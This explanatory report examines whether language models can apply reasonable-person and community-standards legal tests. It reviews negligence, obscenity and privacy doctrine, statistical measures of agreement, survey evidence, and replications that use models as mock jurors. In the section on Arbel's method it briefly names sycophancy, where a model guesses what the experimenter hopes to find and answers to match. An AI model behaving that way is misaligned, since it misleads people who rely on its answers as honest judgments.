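# Can language models reliably apply reasonable-person and community-standards tests?

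## What the tests ask, and what it means to apply them reliably

Many laws leave the person deciding a case to judge what a reasonable person would have done, what a community finds offensive, or how much privacy people may expect. Jurors and judges have answered such questions for about two centuries. Language models, which are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in writing, can now answer them too, cheaply and as often as anyone asks. Whether their answers are good depends on what each legal test requires. The views of ordinary people settle the matter in some tests but are at most evidence in others, where a model could predict a public survey perfectly and still get the law wrong.

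### Rules and standards

Lawyers divide legal provisions into rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, fixes its conditions in advance. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves its content to judgment in each case. That duty requires a lower speed in fog outside a school than on a dry, empty road. Each form has its own drawbacks and typical errors, and many provisions mix the two.

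A researcher can check whether a model applies a speed limit correctly by looking only at the car's speed, but there is no such answer key for "reasonable speed". Researchers usually compare the model's answers with those of a human panel, a group of people who judge the same cases. This comparison is valid only to the extent that the law itself defers to people like those on the panel.

Two families of standards concern us here. A reasonable-person test measures conduct, belief or understanding against that of a hypothetical reasonable person. A community-standards test asks what a given community accepts or finds offensive. (The rulebooks that social media platforms publish under the name "Community Standards" are something else. A company writes them, and a post can break them whether or not any community minds.)

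### The reasonable person in negligence

Under American law, people generally bear the cost of their own injuries, and negligence is the main exception. *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) lists what an injured plaintiff has to show: an injury, a duty of care that the defendant owed, a breach of that duty, and a causal link between the breach and the injury. Defendants breach their duty when they act less carefully than a reasonable person would have in the same circumstances.

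Many lawyers trace the reasonable-person test to the English case of *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove built a haystack near the edge of his land, and people warned him repeatedly that it was a fire hazard. The haystack caught fire and burned down his neighbor's cottages. He argued that he had done the best he could with his limited abilities. The court held him liable anyway, because he had not shown the caution of "a man of ordinary prudence".

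The test is therefore objective. Courts judge the defendant's conduct, ignoring good intentions and mostly ignoring personal limits. Jaeger lists the exceptions, in which courts compare a child of seven with a reasonable child of seven, a doctor with a reasonable doctor, and a blind person with a reasonable blind person. Courts generally make no such allowance for cognitive disability. Wisconsin's highest court, for example, applied the ordinary standard to a teenager who functioned at the level of a preschooler.

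Courts and agencies sometimes also apply the perspective of a particular group. In hostile-workplace cases, some courts have asked how a reasonable woman, or a reasonable member of the plaintiff's racial or ethnic group, would see the conduct. Arbel (2025) notes in *The Generative Reasonable Person* that the Federal Trade Commission judges sales practices aimed at children or the terminally ill by their effect on a reasonable member of that audience. In these cases, even an accurate answer about people in general would not answer the legal question.

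### Obscenity and the community

American obscenity law explicitly refers to a community, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973) still supplies the test. Miller had mass-mailed brochures advertising sexually explicit books and a film. Five reached a restaurant in Newport Beach, California, where the manager and his mother saw them and complained to the police. A jury convicted Miller of a misdemeanor. No majority of the Justices had agreed since 1957 on what made material obscene. In *Miller*, five of them agreed on three conditions that a work must meet before a state may punish its distribution. The Court did not clarify the standard for judging the third condition until *Pope v. Illinois* (1987).

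| Condition | What the jury must find | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Prurient interest | The work as a whole appeals to a shameful or morbid interest in sex | The average person, applying contemporary community standards |
| Patent offensiveness | The work shows, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines | Contemporary community standards, within the limits of the state's definition |
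| Lack of value | The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value | A reasonable person, wherever the trial takes place |

The offensiveness condition combines a rule with a standard. State law must specify in advance which sexual conduct it covers, and the Supreme Court thought this gave dealers fair notice of what might lead to prosecution. The jury then judges whether a particular depiction of that conduct is patently offensive.

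The main dispute was over whose community's standards applied. The trial judge had told the jury to apply California's, and Miller argued on appeal that the Constitution required national ones. The Court rejected that argument. It called prurience and offensiveness "essentially questions of fact", said the country was too big and diverse for a single standard, and described national standards as "hypothetical and unascertainable". The people of Maine or Mississippi did not have to accept what Las Vegas or New York City tolerates, so the same brochure can be lawful in one state and criminal in another. Two juries may even disagree about the same material, which the Court accepted as an ordinary consequence of trial by jury.

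The jury judges the work by its effect on an average person in the community, not on someone unusually sensitive or someone whom nothing could shock. The Court also allowed evidence about that average person, finding no constitutional error in the testimony of the prosecution's expert on California's standards, a police officer who had carried out a statewide survey. For the prurience and offensiveness conditions, then, the output of a model that could predict a good survey of adult Californians would be relevant, but the average view of everyone who writes in English on the internet would not be the right measure, because it describes a different community.

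In *Pope*, the Supreme Court held that it is unconstitutional to have juries judge a work's value by community standards. The trial judges in the cases of attendants at two Illinois adult bookstores had told juries to decide every part of the test, including value, by the views of ordinary adults across the state. The Court reasoned that a work's value does not vary with how widely it is accepted locally, so jurors should ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in it. A footnote adds that a work may have serious value under this standard even if only a minority of the population thinks it does.

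The Justices did not agree on how a jury could do this. Justice Stevens, dissenting, feared that jurors would assume the majority was more reasonable than the minority. Justice Blackmun replied that the decision forbids this, since a majority may not dictate to art critics or scientists what value they find in a work. Justice Scalia joined the majority but doubted that anyone could assess artistic value objectively. He thought the reasonable man would have to be replaced by a "man of tolerably good taste", a description that in his view showed there was no ascertainable standard. He also thought it implausible that a jury applying the standards of all Illinois would convict where a jury applying the reasonable-person standard would not, so the two standards may often give the same verdict. They give different verdicts on work that most people dislike and some people prize. If three readers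 in ten find serious value in a novel, the panel average is "worthless", but a model that accurately reports that average answers the question in *Pope* poorly, because the jury needs to know that those three readers exist.

### Privacy and what society will recognize

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had attached a recording device to the outside of a public telephone booth and overheard Katz passing on betting information. Under earlier U.S. Supreme Court decisions, this would not have been a search because the agents never entered the booth, but the Court held that it was. Justice Harlan, in a separate opinion, stated the test that the Court later adopted. A person must have shown an actual expectation of privacy, and the expectation must be one "that society is prepared to recognize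 as 'reasonable.'"

Although the test refers to society, the Court has often not treated it as a question about public opinion. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it said that even if the defendant expected the numbers he dialed to stay private, society was not prepared to recognize that expectation as reasonable. Verdict's *Why Justice Gorsuch May Have Avoided the Word "Privacy"* (2017) reads the doctrine behind that decision as normative, in that anyone who hands information to a company forfeits the right to privacy in it, whatever people believe. Harlan also came to stress the normative side. *Katz in the Cradle*, a law review article on his later views, opens with his remark that the law's task is to "form and project, as well as mirror and reflect".

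Courts still apply the reasonable-expectation-of-privacy test. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a robbery had obtained from Google the locations of phones within 150 meters of a credit union. A panel of the appeals court had found no reasonable expectation of privacy in two hours of such data, and the full appeals court then split evenly. The Supreme Court held that the police had carried out a search. The vote was six to three, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*. The Court relied partly on the power of the technique, which locates a phone to within about twenty meters every two minutes and lets police reconstruct past movements with almost no effort. It also reasoned that users treat their location history as a personal journal and expect the government to stay out of it.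 A survey could check that claim about users, but it couldn't establish how much surveillance power is too much.

Critics have attacked this mixture. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* reports heavy criticism that *Katz* depends on the Justices' own intuitions about privacy. Law & Liberty's *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy*, an essay hostile to the test, complains that it turned a question of principle into a matter of opinion. Justice Gorsuch voted with the majority in *Chatrie* but refused to apply the test. In a passage that TeachPrivacy quotes, he says the Court has never found a "single rubric" for deciding which expectations deserve protection, and he raises the possibility that the question is empirical. If it is, model predictions of public opinion bear on it directly, but if it is normative, they are only about as relevant as an opinion poll is to any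 other constitutional right.

### Three accounts of reasonableness

Scholars have the same argument about the word "reasonable", and the answer determines how much it matters that a model's judgments match survey responses.

On the descriptive account, reasonable conduct is what people actually do. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote of "a certain average of conduct", and the idea owes much to the average man of the nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet. Its supporters can point to jury instructions, which often explain reasonable care as ordinary care. Jaeger separates this average version from an aspirational one, in which the reasonable person behaves as the better-than-average members of the community do. In both versions the standard is a fact about a population, so a survey can be right or wrong about it. Measuring average conduct requires data on what people do, such as how many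 drivers slow down in fog. A panel's opinions on whether slowing down is reasonable are only a proxy for that data. On the aspirational version, even a standard that matched average conduct perfectly would be too low.

Normative accounts define reasonableness by a principle. The best known is economic and uses a formula from the American judge Learned Hand: a person must take a precaution if its burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. A fence that costs $1,000 and removes a 1% chance of a $200,000 injury is therefore required, since *PL* is $2,000. Other accounts ground the standard in Kantian freedom or in virtuous character. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, Hand gave the classic statement against using custom as the standard. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but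 "strictly it is never its measure", because a whole industry may neglect a precaution it ought to take. On normative accounts, a model's agreement with a survey is neither necessary nor sufficient for applying the test correctly. On the economic account, for example, if the public ignores costs and benefits when it judges care, a model that copies the public will make the same mistake.

Hybrid accounts hold that judgments of reasonableness are partly statistical and partly prescriptive. Baumgartner and Kneer (2023), in *The meaning of 'reasonable'*, quote an example from the legal scholar Kevin Tobia. The defense of duress excuses a crime committed under threats that "a person of reasonable firmness" could not have resisted, and when we apply it we care about both how firm most people would be and how firm a person should be. Jaeger suggests treating reasonableness as a function of several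 inputs, which lets us ask how much weight each one carries. On a hybrid account, a model's agreement with survey responses is partial evidence that it applies the test correctly. Any disagreement needs an explanation, which might be a defect in the model or a good reason to depart from what most people think.

Scholars also dispute whether lay opinion has any authority over a legal term. The legal theorist Felipe Jiménez argues that lawyers and officials control the meaning of legal concepts, so findings about laypeople do not directly show what those concepts mean. Baumgartner and Kneer answer that reasonableness is a special case. Judges routinely decline to define it for jurors, and the philosopher John Gardner described the standard as a way for the law to "pass the buck" to ordinary people. This reply seems right for negligence trials before a jury, and it makes lay judgment important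 even to someone with a normative theory. But a survey is not equivalent to a verdict, because jurors hear evidence, receive instructions and deliberate, while survey respondents usually just read a paragraph and answer questions about it.

Arbel, who proposes using language models to estimate lay judgments of reasonableness, takes a moderate position that fits most of these views. He holds that lay opinion need not determine the legal norm but can inform it, and that a judge who departs from lay opinion should at least do so knowingly. He compares the model to a dictionary that a court consults and may then overrule, a modest role that still requires the model to be accurate.

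### Five meanings of reliability

People who call a model reliable on such questions may mean any of five things, and a model can do well on some while failing others. For example, six of ten panelists might call a remark offensive, while one model, asked about it repeatedly, answers "offensive" every time.

The simplest meaning of "reliably" is that the model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so identical questions can produce different answers. Small changes in wording can shift answers more, and studies that Arbel cites found that survey-style answers changed with the framing of the prompt. The model in the example is perfectly repeatable, but so is a model that always answers "not offensive", which is why repeatability alone isn't evidence of accuracy.

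Reliability can also mean agreement with the panel average, here the majority answer. The model gives that answer every time. But it agrees with a randomly chosen panelist only 60% of the time, the most any fixed answer could achieve on a panel that splits six to four. Two different panelists chosen at random agree even less often, in 21 of the 45 possible pairs, or 47%. A researcher could therefore truthfully report that the model agrees with people more than people agree with one another, even though its answers show none of the panel's disagreement.

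A third meaning of reliability is that the model's answers vary as much as the panel's do. Four in ten panelists found the remark inoffensive, but the model never gives that answer. A second model that randomly answers "offensive" on 60% of its runs and "not offensive" on the rest would match the panel's split.

| | Model that always answers "offensive" | Model that answers "offensive" on 60% of runs |
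|---|---|---|
| Two runs give the same answer | 100% | 52% |
| Agrees with the panel majority | 100% | 60% |
| Agrees with a random panelist | 60% | 52% |
| Share of "not offensive" answers (panel: 40%) | 0% | 40% |

The second model matches the panel's split exactly but scores worse on every other measure. Someone deciding whether the remark stays online would prefer the first model, while a lawyer who wants to know how divided a jury pool is would learn more from the second. A model that simply reported the split as six to four would be even more useful to the lawyer.

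Equal accuracy across groups is also a separate matter, because overall accuracy can hide which group a model disagrees with. Suppose five of the ten panelists belong to the group the remark is about. All five call it offensive, but only one of the other five does. The model that always answers "offensive" agrees with six panelists overall, including everyone in the targeted group but only one of the others. A model that always answers "not offensive" agrees with four overall, none of them in the targeted group. Which failure is worse depends on the test. In a harassment case that applies the standard of a reasonable member of the plaintiff's group, "not offensive" would be badly wrong.

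Finally, applying a test reliably can mean keeping up with change. The *Miller* test uses *contemporary* standards, but a model learns from text written before its training ended. If the panel divides four to six a decade later, an unchanged model that always agreed with the majority will never agree with it. Arbel lists this "value drift" as a limit of the models, along with a "majoritarian bent" that may push minority views aside.

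The legal tests put different weight on these properties. *Miller*'s prurience and offensiveness conditions depend on a community's current average view. After *Pope*, minority views also matter to the value condition. Jury law has never required perfectly repeatable verdicts, though a platform that handles the same joke ten thousand times has good reason to want repeatable decisions.

### Measures of agreement

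Researchers report these comparisons with a few standard statistics, each of which leaves something out. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. It ignores constant differences. If a panel's average ratings of four remarks are 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale of offensiveness, and a model rates them 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is 1. But a platform that removes everything rated 4 or higher would remove two remarks based on the panel's ratings and all four based on the model's. A correlation with panel averages also doesn't show how much panel members disagreed, because averaging removes that information.

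Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which raters of the same items give the same answers. The raw percentage can mislead when one answer is common, since two people who both call most things offensive will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters judge 100 remarks. Each calls 70 offensive, and they agree on 80. By chance, they would both say "offensive" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both say "not offensive" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), for a total chance agreement of 58%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A model that gives one answer to everything has a kappa of zero. If it called all 100 remarks offensive, it would agree with either rater on 70 of them, but the agreement expected by chance is also 70%.

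Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, works with missing ratings, and on numerical scales can weight large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same ten panelists might judge a second remark, which only one of them finds offensive. Pairs of panelists would then disagree 53% of the time about the first remark and 20% about the second, or 37% on average. Shuffling all twenty answers together would make pairs disagree 48% of the time, so alpha is about 0.23, which most researchers would call poor.

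A low alpha can result from careless panelists or an unclear question, in which case better instructions would raise it. It can also occur when the panelists understood the question but disagreed about the remark. If a researcher then treats the majority answer as the truth and scores a model against it, the score ignores the considered judgment of the four people who disagreed with the majority.

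## What surveys show about ordinary judgments of reasonableness

Much of the experimental evidence on reasonableness comes from Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Their answers show fairly consistently that people consider what others usually do when judging reasonableness, but it is less clear what else they consider.

### Between the average and the ideal

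In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) asked some people to estimate reasonable quantities, such as the reasonable number of days to take to accept a business contract that sets no deadline. Other groups estimated the average or ideal number for the same items. For the number of weeks a buyer should have to return a product, the mean answers were four for the average, five for the legally reasonable period and six for the ideal. The reasonable figure also fell between the other two when the ideal was lower than the average. People put average television viewing at four hours a day, reasonable viewing at three and ideal viewing at two.

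In the first experiment, which had 48 participants, the mean reasonable answer fell between the average and the ideal on 17 of 20 questions. The second asked 59 people to imagine they were answering as jurors, and the mean reasonable answer fell in between on 18 of 20. The third asked 217 participants 13 questions closer to real legal disputes, and the result was 11 of 13. By chance, about a third of the answers would fall in between. Tobia takes these results as support for the hybrid account of reasonableness.

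The evidence that the average matters is weaker for judgments made without any legal framing. In the third experiment, the ideal alone predicted those judgments of what was reasonable almost as well as the ideal and the average together. With the legal framing, both clearly contributed.

The results also describe group means. Each participant answered only one kind of question, so nobody observed any one person blending an average with an ideal. Tobia considers another explanation. If a third of people think the ideal refund period is four weeks, a third say five and a third say six, someone who wanted to respect all of these views might call five weeks reasonable without considering what shops actually do. Tobia replies that reasonable answers would then fall on either side of the mean ideal about equally often, whereas nearly all of them fell on the side nearer the average. He accepts that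 this does not definitively refute the other explanation, but it does make the hybrid reading more likely.

Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, then put 33 such questions to 2,351 people in ten countries. Some of the median answers were:

| Question | Country | Average | Legally reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud events per year at a field near homes | Italy | 30 | 20 | 12 |
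| Loud events per year at a field near homes | United States | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Hours of notice before a landlord enters | Germany | 36 | 48 | 55 |
| Hours of notice before a landlord enters | United States | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Weeks of waiting before a criminal trial | Germany | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Lies told per week | Brazil | 13 | 5 | 5 |

In nine of the countries, the reasonable answer was intermediate on at least 85% of the questions. In India it was intermediate on 30%, about what chance would produce. These percentages count ties as intermediate, including the American landlord question, where all three medians were 24 hours. Without ties, Lithuania drops from 100% to 48.5% and India to zero, while the other countries stay above half. The pattern remains under this stricter count, but it looks much less universal.

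Indian respondents also gave a higher figure for the ideal percentage of bullied schoolchildren than for the average one, which may reflect a problem with translation or attention rather than a different idea of reasonableness. The researchers recruited participants through paid panels in some countries, by word of mouth in Brazil, Lithuania and Poland, and with extra course credit in Colombia. The average Lithuanian participant was under 20. For these reasons, Tobia and colleagues warn against treating the differences between countries as real differences in attitude.

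A model being tested could place every reasonable quantity between the average and the ideal and still get the quantities wrong. If the Italian sample is at all representative, a model that gave the American answer of ten loud events would allow half as many as Italians think reasonable.

### Custom and cost in negligence cases

Questions about refund periods differ from negligence cases, in which jurors judge what a defendant did. Jaeger ran four experiments on negligence cases. The first compared custom with the Hand formula, which weighs a precaution's cost against the expected harm it prevents.

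In one of his cases, a transport company had not bought chemical-hauling trucks with reinforced sides, and the plaintiff suffered burns in an accident that those trucks would have prevented. Participants read that the safer trucks were expected to prevent $50,000 in harm. Some read that the trucks cost an extra $25,000, so under the formula the company had to buy them. Others read that they cost an extra $75,000, so under the formula the company did not have to buy them. Participants also read that either 10% or 90% of companies in the same position would have bought the trucks.

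Ninety-nine people decided four cases of this kind using a standard Delaware jury instruction. They gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it. Jaeger combined the two answers into a 21-point scale, on which higher scores mean greater certainty that the defendant was negligent. A second experiment, with 111 people, used much larger cost differences, with the expected harm either nine times the cost of the precaution or one ninth of it.

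| Mean negligence score | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 90% would have taken the precaution | 15.25 | 15.13 |
| 10% would have taken it | 10.27 | 12.10 |
| *Effect of custom* | *4.98* | *3.02* |
| Precaution cost less than the expected harm | 13.31 | 13.53 |
| Precaution cost more than the expected harm | 12.20 | 13.70 |
| *Effect of cost* | *1.11* | *−0.18* |

The effect of custom was large enough to change verdicts. In the first experiment, participants found negligence 77% of the time when most companies would have taken the precaution and 49% of the time when few would have. The 1.1-point effect of cost was not statistically significant (p = .134), and it disappeared when Jaeger made the differences in cost larger. He acknowledges that this does not prove cost has no effect. But participants had the exact figures and plenty of time, so if cost mattered much to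 them, the experiments should have detected it. Arbel has since repeated the experiment with language models.

Only 19 of the 99 participants followed custom in all four cases. Five followed the Hand formula in all four, and the other 75 followed neither consistently. When the company had done what most companies do and the precaution was not worth its cost, 42% of participants still found negligence. Jaeger suspects that some of them weighed considerations he had not varied, and that others thought a company should pay for the injuries it causes.

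Hindsight may also have influenced these judgments, since every case ended with an injury. Tobia and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment in which mock jurors judged therapists who had assessed how dangerous a patient was. Of the jurors who learned that the patient had later become violent, 24% found the therapist negligent, compared with 6% of those who learned that he had not and 9% of those who learned nothing about the outcome. A model that closely matched such a panel would reproduce its hindsight bias. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, asks what concept would remain without such biases. He thinks the evidence counts against both intuitive cost-benefit analysis and a demanding moral criterion, and favors something in between.

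A defender of the economic account can object that Jaeger's jury instruction, which defines negligence as "the lack of ordinary care", invites people to think about what is ordinary. Tobia and colleagues raise this objection but point out that the instruction is representative, and that real instructions rarely if ever mention the Hand formula. They also report that when Jaeger tried his materials on a small class of law and economics students at Vanderbilt University, nearly all of them applied the economic standard, so people with the training can reason this way. However, in a survey of more than 600 American law professors that Tobia and colleagues cite, only 40% said that what is efficient should inform assessments of reasonableness, while 84% said this of what is ordinary or customary and 70% of what is good or fair.

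Jaeger's last two experiments tested whether people compare the defendant with average or with better-than-average conduct. He dropped the cost information and varied the share of others who would have avoided the accident from 0% to 90%. Negligence scores should jump at around 50% if people apply an average standard, or much earlier, as soon as the most careful people would have acted differently, if they apply an aspirational one. Scores rose fairly steadily with no clear jump at either point, from 10.85 to 15.77 among 60 people judging companies and from 6.60 to 13.74 among 53 people judging individuals. A model that switched its verdict at exactly 50% would therefore match the average-standard theory better than it matched these results.

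### Which personal features people keep

The law makes allowances for some of a defendant's characteristics and ignores others. In the Stanford-led study *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg (2026) examined which ones ordinary people would take into account. They wrote 11 cases and listed five demographic characteristics, five dispositions and five actions for each defendant. In one case, Nadia, a 34-year-old software engineer whose husband has been jailed for abusing her, shoots him when he comes home drunk, threatens to kill her and starts hitting her.

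One group of 150 people rated how relevant, controllable and normal each feature was. Another 200 people, in four sets of 50, each did one of four tasks. Those asked which features a reasonable person in the defendant's situation would share with the defendant selected 59% of them. Those asked which features would be different selected only 6%, almost all of them actions. In Nadia's case, the main one was that she had not sought help after an earlier visit to the emergency room. Normality was the best predictor of what people kept. Each extra point on the seven-point normality scale multiplied the odds of keeping a feature by about 3.7. People tended to change features that were abnormal and under the defendant's control.

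Participants therefore seem to start from the actual defendant and correct the unusual choices. They left many features undecided, which suggests to Wu and colleagues that people imagine a reasonable person only in as much detail as the case requires.

Another 50 participants rated, from 0 to 100, whether particular versions of the reasonable person were the right ones to consider, such as "a reasonable woman" in Nadia's case. A generic reasonable person averaged 68. Versions with a demographic characteristic averaged 55, but many individual ratings were near 0 or 100, so a model that answered 55 would match the average but few of the participants' own ratings. Wu and colleagues describe participants as deeply split, although they have not yet worked out how much of the split reflects disagreement between people and how much reflects differences between characteristics. Ratings could also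 split if, for instance, everyone agreed that Nadia's sex matters and her red hair does not, but only a split between people would lead jurors to disagree.

### What a community accepts and what its members think it accepts

Obscenity law requires jurors to judge their community's standards, and two older studies suggest that this is harder than it sounds. In *Discrepancies between the Legal Code and Community Standards for Sex and Violence* (1995), Linz, Donnerstein and colleagues randomly assigned each person in a representative sample of western Tennessee residents to watch sexually explicit films from an obscenity prosecution, violent material or control material.

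Residents who watched the sexually explicit films did not think the films appealed to a shameful or morbid interest in sex or were patently offensive. By their judgment, the films did not meet two of the three conditions that *Miller* sets for punishing their distribution. Residents said they would be much less accepting of such films if they showed rape or bondage, and almost none would accept performers under 18. Linz and colleagues found no evidence that a majority accepted the violent "slasher" films, but obscenity law has historically covered only sexual material.

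The residents also believed that most people in their community tolerated the slasher films, but the study found no such majority. Jurors are in a similar position, because the Supreme Court held in *Hamling v. United States* (1974) that they may rely on their own knowledge of the average person's views. According to Linz and colleagues, no court had required a poll or other empirical evidence of community standards in an obscenity case.

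Scott, Eitle and Skovron (1990), in *Obscenity and the Law*, tested whether a random sample of adults could apply local standards on sexual material. People's own standards best predicted what they thought the community's standards were. This fits the false-consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's views. Two jurors from the same town may therefore honestly report different community standards. The finding does not prove that anyone was wrong, since a person's own opinion is some evidence of what the neighbors think. People may treat the reasonable person similarly. Wu and colleagues cite research suggesting that judgments of reasonableness often follow people's standards for their own behavior.

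This is compatible with the Tennessee result, where people thought their neighbors were more tolerant than they themselves were. Suppose three residents rate their own tolerance of a film at 2, 4 and 6, and guess that the community's tolerance is 4, 5 and 6, respectively. The stricter residents imagine a stricter community, so their own ratings predict their guesses perfectly. But the average guess is 5, while the true average is 4.

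The wording of the question therefore matters when building a human panel. People may give different answers when asked whether they want to watch a film, whether they accept that other adults may watch it, or whether they think their neighbors accept it. In *Saliba v. State* (1985), an Indiana court approved a poll on whether it was acceptable for "the average adult" to see sexual material, and said that material can be acceptable even if most of the community does not want to see it. For *Miller*'s purposes, the safest benchmark for a model is probably a random local sample of people reporting what they themselves would accept for other adults. Their guesses about their neighbors show what jurors are likely to believe, which may differ from what the community accepts.

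### From survey answers to jury verdicts

None of these participants sat on a jury. Jaeger defends his method by citing a review of research on mock juries, which found little sign that conclusions depended on how realistic the materials were or on whether the participants were students or members of the public. The review gives some reason to trust general findings, such as the importance of custom, but less reason to trust exact figures, because volunteers on a national website are not a random sample of any court's jury pool. The Tennessee study is stronger in this respect, though it describes one region in the 1990s.

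Short written cases also remove much of what makes a trial difficult. Jaeger told his participants exactly how many others would have taken the precaution. Real jurors usually have to guess, and the research on projection suggests they may base their guess on what they would have done themselves. Jaeger's participants also had to answer a question about the jury instruction correctly before continuing, and they could reread the instruction with every case. In an earlier study he cites, fewer than 40% of mock jurors could identify the definition of negligence afterwards.

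The biggest omission in these surveys is deliberation. In Jaeger's first experiment, 77% of verdicts were for negligence when the precaution was common and 49% when it was rare. If twelve-person juries were drawn at random from people with those leanings, a majority would initially favor negligence about 96% of the time when the precaution was common and about 36% when it was rare. If the initial majority always prevailed, the 28-point gap in individual verdicts would become a 60-point gap in jury verdicts. Deliberation could also shrink the gap, for example if one juror persuaded the others to take the cost figures seriously. Jaeger's participants decided alone, so his data cannot show which would happen.

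## Legal experiments repeated with models in place of people

Researchers have started to rerun published legal experiments with language models as the participants, which costs far less than paying people. In most of these reruns, the facts that change people's answers also change the models' answers, but often by a very different amount. The models' answers also usually vary less than people's.

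### Arbel's method

Arbel wanted to know whether models have absorbed how ordinary people judge reasonableness. A model asked directly may recite legal doctrine memorized in training, which reveals nothing about lay judgment. It may also guess what the experimenter hopes to find and answer accordingly, which AI researchers call sycophancy. For example, a model that sees two versions of a case side by side can infer that the difference between them is supposed to matter.

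His solution treats each session with a model as a separate participant in a randomized trial. He sent every case through a programming interface that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. A model told that 90% of companies took a precaution therefore couldn't see the 10% version and adjust its answer to contrast with it. This makes it harder for the model to guess that the figure is important, but not impossible, because even a single case that mentions 90% hints at it.

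In the consent experiment, each simulated person read a randomly assigned version of the story, so a difference in responses between the versions is unlikely to come from differences between the simulated people who read them. In the negligence experiment, each simulated person judged all four cases, as Jaeger's participants had, but in four separate sessions.

Arbel then compared how scores changed between conditions instead of comparing the raw scores. If a model has learned from court decisions that shops must salt icy sidewalks, its negligence scores should be higher by about the same amount whether 10% or 90% of shops salt theirs. Subtracting one condition's average score from the other's should therefore remove that effect. He counted a model as aligned with people if its scores moved in the same direction as theirs, so he also didn't have to assume that a model's score of 6 was equivalent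 to a person's.

Subtraction removes the effect of memorized doctrine but not of memorized findings. The three experiments Arbel repeated appeared in law reviews in 2020 and 2021, years before the release of the models he tested. A model trained on Jaeger's article might reproduce Jaeger's result for that reason alone. Arbel accepts that he cannot completely rule this out. A stricter test would use human results that could not have been in the models' training data, and some of the later studies come closer to that.

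He also used persona prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a person with stated characteristics. One persona was Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner with a high school education who leans Democratic. He ran every experiment with and without personas to see whether they helped.

### Custom and cost in the negligence experiment

Arbel lists eight models and writes in his discussion that all eight captured the main patterns, but the negligence experiment used only seven. The 5,544 planned answers he reports equal seven models times 99 personas times four cases times two prompting conditions. Of those answers, 5,529 were usable.

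The effects below are differences on Jaeger's 21-point negligence scale. The human figures come from his first experiment.

| | People | Models with personas | Models without personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of custom | 4.98 | 9.71 | 8.50 |
| Effect of cost | 1.11 | 4.41 | 6.75 |
| Custom effect divided by cost effect | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Like people, the models gave more weight to what others usually do than to whether the precaution was worth its cost. With personas, six of the seven models showed this ranking, the exception being Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its custom effect of 6.23 was closer to the human figure than most, but its cost effect was too large for custom to rank first. Mistral Medium was closest to people on the two effects together, with 7.42 for custom and 1.69 for cost.

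Arbel argues that memorized doctrine cannot explain the ranking, because under the doctrine in legal texts, custom is only evidence of reasonable care and the decision should rest on costs and benefits. This is a good argument that the models were not simply reciting doctrine. But they responded to cost about four times as strongly as people did, as one would expect if they had also learned some of that doctrine.

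Arbel also suggests that people do care about cost and Jaeger's study was too small to show it, but this seems unlikely. The 95% confidence interval for the human cost effect ran from −0.35 to 2.56, far below 4.41, and the effect disappeared when Jaeger repeated the experiment with much larger cost differences. Arbel used only the first experiment as his benchmark. Since the models reacted strongly to modest cost differences, they might well rank cost above custom in the second experiment.

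Personas reduced the models' average error on the effect of cost from 5.64 to 3.30 points but increased it on the effect of custom from 3.52 to 4.72. Without personas, the models gave custom and cost nearly equal weight. A lawyer who asks a chatbot about a negligence case in the ordinary way, without a persona, would therefore get a less accurate account of how jurors rank the two considerations.

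### Consent and hidden fees

The second replication used an experiment by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers. A customer buys a product mainly to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the product to charity. In one version, the clerk lies about what the product is, calling a camera a bicycle. In the other, the clerk describes the product truthfully but lies about the points. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how much the lie mattered to the customer and whether the customer had consented.

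| Mean rating | Lie about the product | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| How much the lie mattered: people | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| How much the lie mattered: models | 5.00 | 6.41 |
| Whether the customer consented: people | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Whether the customer consented: models | 2.08 | 2.42 |

People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, but they also saw more consent in that version. Legal doctrine suggests the reverse. The models reproduced this combination. With personas, seven of the eight models rated consent higher after the lie about the points, and seven rated that lie as more important. Gemini 2.5 Pro was again an exception, with a consent shift of −0.10 that was indistinguishable from zero.

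By Arbel's criterion this is a success, but people and models fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint of 4. On average, people leaned toward saying that the customer who was deceived about the points had consented, while the models clearly leaned toward saying that the customer had not. A judge who asked the models whether ordinary people see consent in this case would get the wrong answer, even though the models' scores shift in the right direction. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models reluctant to find consent where there has been deception, though his design cannot test this.

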